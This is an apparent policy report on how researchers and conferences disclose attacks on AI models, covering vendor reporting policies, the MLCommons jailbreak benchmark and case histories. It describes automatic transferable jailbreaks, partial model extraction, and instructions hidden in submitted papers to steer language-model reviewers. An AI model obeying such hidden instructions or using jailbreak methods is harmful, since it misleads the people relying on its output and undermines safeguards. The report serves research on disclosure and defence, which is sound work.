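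Another obstacle is the work that disclosure takes. Language researchers often have to test an attack on many models to impress reviewers, and Lent and colleagues point out that disclosure does not scale as easily as testing. A program can run an attack on 20 companies' models overnight, but someone then has to find the right contact at each company, explain the result and answer questions.

A better comparison would take papers that attacked the same commercial chatbots in the same year and measure how often those at NeurIPS, USENIX Security and the language-processing conferences reported warning the owners. If USENIX papers reported warnings much more often, rules or customs would be the likely cause. If the rates were similar, most of the gap in the existing audits would come from differences in which systems the papers attacked.

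The closest thing so far to an audit of whether NeurIPS authors warn system owners is the organisers' remark that submissions in 2021 regularly described attacks on deployed systems without adequate warning. The organisers gave no count, and their remark also covered rejected papers. Outsiders could audit the accepted papers, because NeurIPS publishes them with their checklists. They would need to pick out the papers whose target had an owner able to respond, and record whom the authors had warned and when. If a paper didn't mention a warning, they could email its authors. The replies might be incomplete or self-serving, but they would help to distinguish teams that warned nobody from teams that gave a warning and didn't report it.

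### Which flaws vendors accept

Authors can follow a company's procedure for reporting flaws only if the company has one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies with substantial AI products, drawn from the product lists of the market-research firm Gartner. They searched for each company's policy on reporting security flaws, including any bug bounty, which pays people for such reports. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

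The companies that develop the models did better, with only 8% having no reporting channel and 48% mentioning AI flaws. Many attack papers concern these companies' models, so the 36% figure probably overstates how often researchers would have nowhere to report an attack.

Whether a company wants the report depends on the kind of flaw. The table shows how many times the policies accepted or excluded some common kinds.

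| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false answers that a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because most policies do not mention these flaws. Still, companies were most willing to accept reports of attacks that expose data or copy a valuable model, and they usually excluded jailbreaks. A NeurIPS author who extracts a model's parameters will probably find a company willing to accept the report, but one who finds a jailbreak may learn that the company's policy excludes it.

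Companies gave several reasons for exclusions. Google said in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That is reasonable when a user tricks a chatbot into being rude, but not when the user gets instructions for hurting other people. OpenAI said in its policy that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Meta excluded results that nobody could reproduce consistently, and consistent reproduction is difficult with models that answer the same question differently each time.

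A company may still respond to a report about a flaw that its policy excludes. Eight companies, including OpenAI, directed people to an unpaid channel such as a web form or a safety address. Other companies acted on flaws that their policies did not mention. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, fixed prompt-injection flaws although its policy did not mention AI. In such cases, a researcher has to write without knowing whether anyone will answer. Piao and colleagues mention one academic team that got little response when it warned about a flaw in several commercial language systems. Most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

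Companies with policies on AI flaws also tended to treat researchers better. About 65% of these policies specified how soon the company would respond, compared with 31% of other policies, and 67% offered some protection from legal action, compared with 18%. An author who worries about a lawsuit may reasonably hesitate to contact a company that doesn't offer that protection.

Many products run on another company's model, which also complicates warning the owner. If an attack on a travel company's chatbot succeeds, the cause may lie in the travel company's own settings or in the model it rents. The researcher may not know whose model it is, so Piao and colleagues want such companies either to forward reports or to say which model they use.

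Policies have changed quickly. Researchers published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but the first policies in the study to list such attacks as acceptable were Google's and Microsoft's, in 2023. At least twenty companies updated their AI provisions in 2024. The study's data end in August 2025, a year before Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the leading developers' routes for reporting jailbreaks.

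### Disclosure designed for AI flaws

Vendors are reluctant partly because machine-learning models differ from ordinary software. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a patch for a model often fixes only part of the vulnerability, and may be expensive or make the model perform worse. CSET therefore recommends that disclosures focus on ways to reduce the damage.

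*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a separate system for reporting problems with models. Its premise is that everyone expects a model to make mistakes. The owner of a spam filter learns almost nothing from a report that one unwanted email got through, and even thousands of such emails may require only new training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get messages past the filter at will.

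They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside what the developer designed the model to do. This covers many problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities, such as bias against a group of people. The proposal has four parts:

- **Fuller model cards.** A model card is a document that describes a model's uses and limits. Developers would state in detail what each model is for, so that others could judge whether a behaviour was a flaw.
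- **A scope that can grow.** If many people started to use a model for something its developer had not foreseen, that use would come under the system too.
- **An independent panel.** It would settle disputes between the developer and the person who reported the flaw.
- **Automatic checks.** Software would help to reproduce the reported behaviour, so that people would not have to test every claim by hand.

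Under this system, a company could not dismiss a jailbreak just because its bug bounty excluded jailbreaks. If the company stated in the model card that the model should refuse to help with weapons, a prompt that reliably got such help would reveal a flaw. A company could try to avoid reports by describing its model's purpose very narrowly, which is one reason to let the scope grow. The panel would matter most when the evidence is statistical. Cattell and colleagues warn that a company can reject a valid report by saying its system is performing within normal limits, and outsiders usually lack the data to show otherwise. The automatic checks would have to run soon after a report, before the company changed the model.

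The proposal complements the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want because it focuses on deciding what counts as a flaw. That would help NeurIPS authors when a system's owner does not consider their finding a flaw.

### How MLCommons publishes jailbreak results

A benchmark raises a further problem because it compares several companies' models in public. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe how MLCommons handled this in October 2026 in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight models with published parameters on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

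MLCommons published each model's overall grade and how much its safety fell under attack. It also gave results by type of harm and broad category of attack, combined across all eight models. It withheld the rewritten prompts, the code and the identity of the particular attacks. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full records under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed how the attacks work.

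Some of this secrecy protects the benchmark itself, because developers who had the prompts could train their models to refuse them without making the models safer in general. So not all of the withheld material is dangerous, and readers cannot tell which parts are.

MLCommons treated every release decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. It expects never to publish more than combined results for weapons capable of mass harm. For the other types of harm, it withheld the results for individual models mainly because they were not yet accurate enough. Its automatic judge still made too many errors, and there were only 24 original requests for each type of harm.

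Before publication, MLCommons showed preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members of its working group and to outside experts. Its policy also provides for notifying the models' providers. Because all eight models had published parameters, a provider could have stopped the release only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. A company that controlled the only copy of its model might have claimed a veto.

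Notifying the owner also helps less here than it would with a commercial chatbot. The research organisation FAR.AI took a more direct approach with its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well models withstand jailbreaks. It privately gave the affected providers complete transcripts of the successful attacks. A provider that runs its own model can use these to see which requests got through and start blocking them. MLCommons is contributing to an international standard that covers responsible disclosure for AI testing, and plans to revise its own approach for the next version of the benchmark.

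## How particular findings reached the public

Audits of disclosure cover many papers but rarely record dates. A few well-known findings are better documented, so we can see who learned of each one first and whether a conference influenced how it was disclosed.

### Adversarial examples, 2013 to 2014

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported adversarial examples that fooled deep networks. These models, built from many layers of simple calculations, had recently become the best programs for recognising objects. The researchers posted a preprint on 21 December 2013 and revised it the following February. The paper then appeared in the conference track of the second ICLR, held in Banff from 14 to 16 April 2014.

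The finding was public almost four months before the conference. ICLR may still have influenced the timing, because a paper posted in December for an April meeting could well have been written for the submission deadline.

The researchers had no single company to warn, because the weakness affected a whole class of models.

People soon treated *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* as the beginning of the subject. A reading group at Carnegie Mellon University discussed it in November 2014, and the slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), call it the first paper on adversarial examples. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) reject that starting date and trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words in a spam email could get it past a filter and leave it readable. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages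 inside pictures, where filters that read only text could not detect them. NeurIPS held a workshop on machine learning and computer security in 2007.

The 2013 result also had a close competitor. According to the University of Liechtenstein, Battista Biggio, Pavel Laskov and Blaine Nelson devised an attack on already trained models in 2013, and Szegedy's group discovered the same phenomenon independently. Biggio's team presented its work at a European machine-learning conference that September, three months before Szegedy's group released its preprint. The university was announcing an award to Laskov, and Biggio co-wrote the other account of these events, so both sources have an interest in the earlier date. The dates of the two papers are not in dispute, however.

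The 2013 paper would still have been online as a preprint if ICLR had rejected it, and other researchers were already close to the same result. It probably became famous because it was about deep networks, which were spreading quickly and which most people had assumed processed images roughly as humans do. By the end of 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 preprints on the subject from the previous two years.

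Conferences added prestige later. The paper was runner-up for ICLR's first Test of Time award in 2024, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*. ICML had already given its own Test of Time award to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov on poisoning an older kind of classifier, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022).

### A contest at NeurIPS, 2017

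In 2017, researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, organised a contest in the NeurIPS competition programme. Some teams wrote programs that altered pictures to fool image classifiers, while others entered classifiers built to resist such changes. The organisers limited how far a program could change each pixel and ran the attacks against the defences.

Nobody had to warn a vendor, because every target was a classifier that a team had entered for others to attack. The organisers decided which kinds of attack counted and how to score them, and some teams presumably wrote programs they would not otherwise have written. This is the clearest example here of a conference causing people to make attacks.

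The contest was also a weak test of defences, because teams had to submit their attacks without knowing the details of the defences they would face. The runner-up defence randomly resized and padded images. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated a published defence based on the same idea. A team could therefore do well at NeurIPS with a defence that would fail once attackers had studied it.

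### A jailbreak preprint, July 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) presented a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. The researchers developed the jailbreaks on versions of Vicuna, a language model that anyone can download, and found that the same jailbreaks worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. A model could therefore be vulnerable even if the company that made it kept its parameters secret.

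Before publishing, the researchers told the companies running the closed models what they had found. The preprint does not give the dates of these warnings. The researchers wrote that the printed examples "will likely cease to function", but they did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

At least one example still worked when the public could read it. The software developer Simon Willison reported in a blog post that he tried one on ChatGPT on 27 July 2023 and got the result the researchers had described (Willison (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). This was a single test, and OpenAI may have blocked the example soon afterwards, but it shows that a warning before publication did not guarantee a fix by then.

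The researchers published their method in full, along with the code and the harmful requests they had used for testing. They argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually discover them. People were also already sharing jailbreaks written by hand, so the researchers expected their release to cause little additional harm for the time being.

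Part of this argument is hard to reconcile with the emphasis elsewhere in the preprint on how most earlier automatic attacks had failed against such models. Apparently nobody had combined the components this well before, even though they may have been public and easy to combine. A skilled team could probably have done so within months, but less skilled people could now use the finished code, and the argument about dedicated teams does not cover them.

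No conference took part in the release. Anyone could read the preprint and run the program as soon as both were online, so a conference could later have brought the method more readers but could not have withdrawn it by rejecting the paper.

### Extracting part of a commercial model, 2023 to 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's older language models using less than $20 of ordinary queries. They also worked out the width of two versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The width is one of the main numbers that determine a model's size, and companies usually keep it secret. The attack does not recover the rest of the model, so nobody could have used it to copy ChatGPT.

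The researchers published a timeline in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The table combines this timeline with the date on the paper's preprint and the review calendar of ICML, which accepted the paper.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | The researchers think of the method but see no interesting use for it |
| October 2023 | They realise that it would work on commercial language models |
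| November 2023 | They build a working version |
| December 2023 | They warn the vulnerable companies |
| 1 February 2024 | ICML's deadline for full papers passes |
| 3 March 2024 | OpenAI changes its service, shortly after Google |
| 11 March 2024 | The researchers post the preprint |
| 20 March 2024 | ICML shows authors their reviews |
| 1 May 2024 | ICML announces its decisions |
| 21 July 2024 | The conference opens in Vienna |

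The companies' changes and the 90-day disclosure period determined when the public learned of the attack. The preprint appeared eight days after OpenAI's fix and 51 days before ICML's decisions. ICML later gave the paper a Best Paper award, which must have brought it more readers, but by then the attack no longer worked cheaply on the services it was designed for.

ICML's submission deadline came a month before OpenAI's repair, so some reviewers, unlike the public, may have had a description of a working attack on ChatGPT for several weeks.

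The researchers got OpenAI's permission before extracting any parameters, checked the results with the company, and then deleted the data. They also told several companies about the attack even though their services were not vulnerable to it, because a variant might have worked. They published the widths of the two older models but, under their agreement with OpenAI, withheld those of the GPT-3.5 models.

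This left readers with a result that only OpenAI could confirm. To make up for it, Carlini and colleagues also ran the attack on six models with published parameters, whose true widths anyone can check. The attack's estimate was within one unit of the true width for five of them. For the sixth, a small version of GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768, and they traced the difference to a peculiarity of that model. Authors who attack a commercial service can often test their method on models with published parameters too, which reduces the conflict between disclosure and reproducibility.

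However, few teams could repeat the whole procedure. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so the team had colleagues at both companies that had to act. A doctoral student without such contacts might have waited much longer for an answer.

The fix was also unusually easy, because Google and OpenAI could restrict a combination of features that few customers needed. This made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered those features, so its models had not been vulnerable. Developers have no comparable feature to restrict when a jailbreak exploits the way they train a model.

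### Biological models at a workshop, 2025

Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences and can propose new sequences. Researchers use them to design drugs, but someone might also use them to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. In December 2025 NeurIPS hosted a workshop in San Diego on how to prevent such misuse. A list compiled at the University of Virginia, *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025), has six talks and 32 posters.

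The programme covered both attacks and defences. One of the six talks was on jailbreaking DNA models, and two others were on removing dangerous knowledge from a model or keeping it out of the training data. Several posters reported tests of existing safeguards. In one, researchers retrained a genome model whose parameters had been published to see whether its safeguards would survive. The programme also included papers on ordinary chatbots and a few with no obvious connection to security.

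The papers were on OpenReview by 1 December, five days before the workshop. Some abstracts carried a prominent warning about harmful content, which prepared readers but did not restrict access. Teams may have left dangerous details out of their papers or warned a model's developers, but the programme does not record this. Warning developers could have achieved little in at least three cases, since the titles refer to models with published parameters.

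The workshop's own organisers chose the papers, as at other NeurIPS workshops. They considered the subject "dangerously underexplored" and wanted AI researchers and biologists to work on it together.

A call for papers on such a narrow theme could prompt research that people would not otherwise have done, or it could collect work they had already finished. Comparing the date of the call with the dates of the earliest preprints could show which happened. If most of the preprints were older than the call, the workshop mainly gave existing findings an audience.

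### Hidden instructions in papers under review, 2026

Conferences have also become a target, because authors can hide instructions in a paper telling a language model to praise it. NeurIPS forbids this, and its handbook also describes a grey area in which authors choose their wording to please a language model without hiding anything. The organisers warn reviewers about this practice but do not say how to recognise it.

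ICML used the same technique on its reviewers. In 2026 it had one policy that banned reviewers from using language models and another that allowed limited help with understanding papers and polishing reviews. Reviewers stated a preference, and ICML applied the ban only to those who had chosen it or would accept either policy. It then hid an instruction in every submitted PDF telling a language model to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

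*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced on 18 March that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model had used one in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. A person checked every case. The organisers deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had been caught in more than half of their reviews.

Some of the 506 were reciprocal reviewers, who must review other people's papers to submit their own. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because these reviewers had broken the rule. The announcement first attributed the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers. A correction on 26 March reduced this to 398 reviewers, since the other 108 had no active submission that depended on their reviews.

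ICML rejected hundreds of papers for reasons unrelated to their content. If any of them described attacks, their authors had seven weeks to submit them to NeurIPS before its 6 May deadline, and could post them online in the meantime.

The organisers put the risk of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000, but expected to miss many offenders. A reviewer could find and remove the instruction, use a model that ignored it, or rewrite the chatbot's answer. In tests before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The trap had also been public for almost the entire review period, so it mainly caught people who copied a chatbot's answer without much thought.

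A later survey suggests that many reviewers who broke the rule were not caught. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that 22.5% of responding reviewers under the strict policy admitted to using a language model. The 506 reviewers caught would match that rate only if the policy covered about 2,250 of ICML's more than 17,000 reviewers. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the survey had 1,486 respondents across both policies, and they may differ from those who did not respond. Someone who asked a chatbot to explain one equation also broke the rule but would have left no trace in the review.

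Many researchers think using language models to review papers makes the reviews worse, but there is little sign that it changes which papers get in. In a randomised part of the same study, assigning reviewers to a strict or permissive policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. Many people broke the rules under both policies, so this is more a comparison of the policies than of reviewing with and without a language model.

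For attack papers, the greater concern is secrecy, because a submission may describe an unrepaired flaw. If each of three reviewers independently has a 22.5% chance of using a language model against the rules, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.775³, or about 53%. Not all of them would upload the whole paper, and the 22.5% figure comes from ICML, so the rate may be different at NeurIPS. But a team that submits during a disclosure period cannot be sure that only its reviewers will see the paper.

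NeurIPS adopted the trap a few months later. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reported that the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, using a method shared by Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair. The organisers refused to discuss the details because that would make the trap less effective.

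Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, noticed a hidden instruction in a submission he was reviewing when he converted it to another file format. He assumed that the authors had broken the ban on hidden instructions and at first recommended rejecting their paper, but changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing, and in the copy of her own paper that the organisers had prepared for its reviewers.

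The secrecy therefore put innocent authors at risk. NeurIPS told reviewers who asked about the hidden text not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who noticed it and did not ask could have lowered a score without anyone knowing why. NeurIPS could have avoided this by telling all reviewers in advance that the organisers had added the text. That warning would also have weakened the trap, although ICML still caught 506 people after its trap became known.

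Auer thinks the practice damages the trust that reviewing depends on, while Shah reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of careless machine-written reviews. Shah ran the ICML trap, so people who approved of it may have been more likely to tell him.

### Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in some of the codes that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical and do not concern machine-learning models, but the companies also had to decide what to publish, and they did so outside peer review. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The findings do not affect the newer standards designed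 to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who got a warning | When the public learned of it | Role of a conference | What the researchers or organisers withheld | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial examples | No single owner to warn | Preprint, 21 December 2013 | ICLR included the paper in April 2014 | Nothing known | No general repair |
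| NeurIPS contest | Nobody needed one | During the 2017 contest | NeurIPS invited the attacks | Details of the defences, until after the attacks were in | Not applicable |
| Transferable jailbreaks | Companies with closed models, before publication | Preprint, July 2023 | None in the release | Little, since the code was public | One example still worked on 27 July |
| Extraction of a model's last layer | Vulnerable companies, December 2023 | Preprint, 11 March 2024 | ICML accepted it on 1 May 2024 | Width of the GPT-3.5 models | By 3 March 2024 |
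| Biological models | Not recorded in the programme | On OpenReview by 1 December 2025 | A NeurIPS workshop selected the papers | Not recorded in the programme | Impossible for copies already downloaded |
| Hidden instructions | Reviewers knew the rule; the trap was meant to be secret | During reviewing in 2026 | ICML and NeurIPS planted them | NeurIPS kept the details secret | Not applicable |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | The US government | December 2026 | None | Methods and dates of discovery | Companies' own systems due in the first half of 2027 |

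In all three cases that began with a preprint, the authors chose when to release their findings, and they coordinated the release of the model extraction attack with the companies. Acceptance may have mattered more at the biology workshop, where the organisers' selection could have made some papers public for the first time.

These cases are a poor sample of attack research because they were chosen for being well known. A finding that spreads quickly as a preprint is more likely to become famous than one that nobody sees until a conference publishes it, so a list of famous cases tends to leave out the papers for which acceptance made the most difference. It also leaves out attacks that researchers abandoned after a rejection and those they never posted because a company asked them not to.

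Fame also distorts the history of the findings. Many researchers have dated the study of attacks to 2014, overlooking a decade of earlier work on spam filters, so they may be equally wrong about which paper or conference made a later attack important.

Successful disclosures are probably overrepresented too, because researchers have more reason to publish a timeline when a company thanks them and fixes the flaw than when nobody answers their email. In the best-documented case here, both companies that made fixes also had employees among the authors.

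*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), a less famous paper, describes how researchers copied commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. The researchers told Cohere and OpenAI a little over a month before posting their work, about a third of the notice that Carlini's team gave. They also withheld more than Carlini's team did, keeping the copied models and the training code private but offering access to other researchers on request. The paper's ethics statement mentions no fix by either company.

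A random sample would be more informative. Someone could draw 100 attack papers from recent NeurIPS proceedings and compare the date each first appeared online with the date of the acceptance decision. If 80 had been public before the decision, acceptance could have determined the release of at most 20, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. They could also ask the researchers who wrote the other 20 why they had waited.
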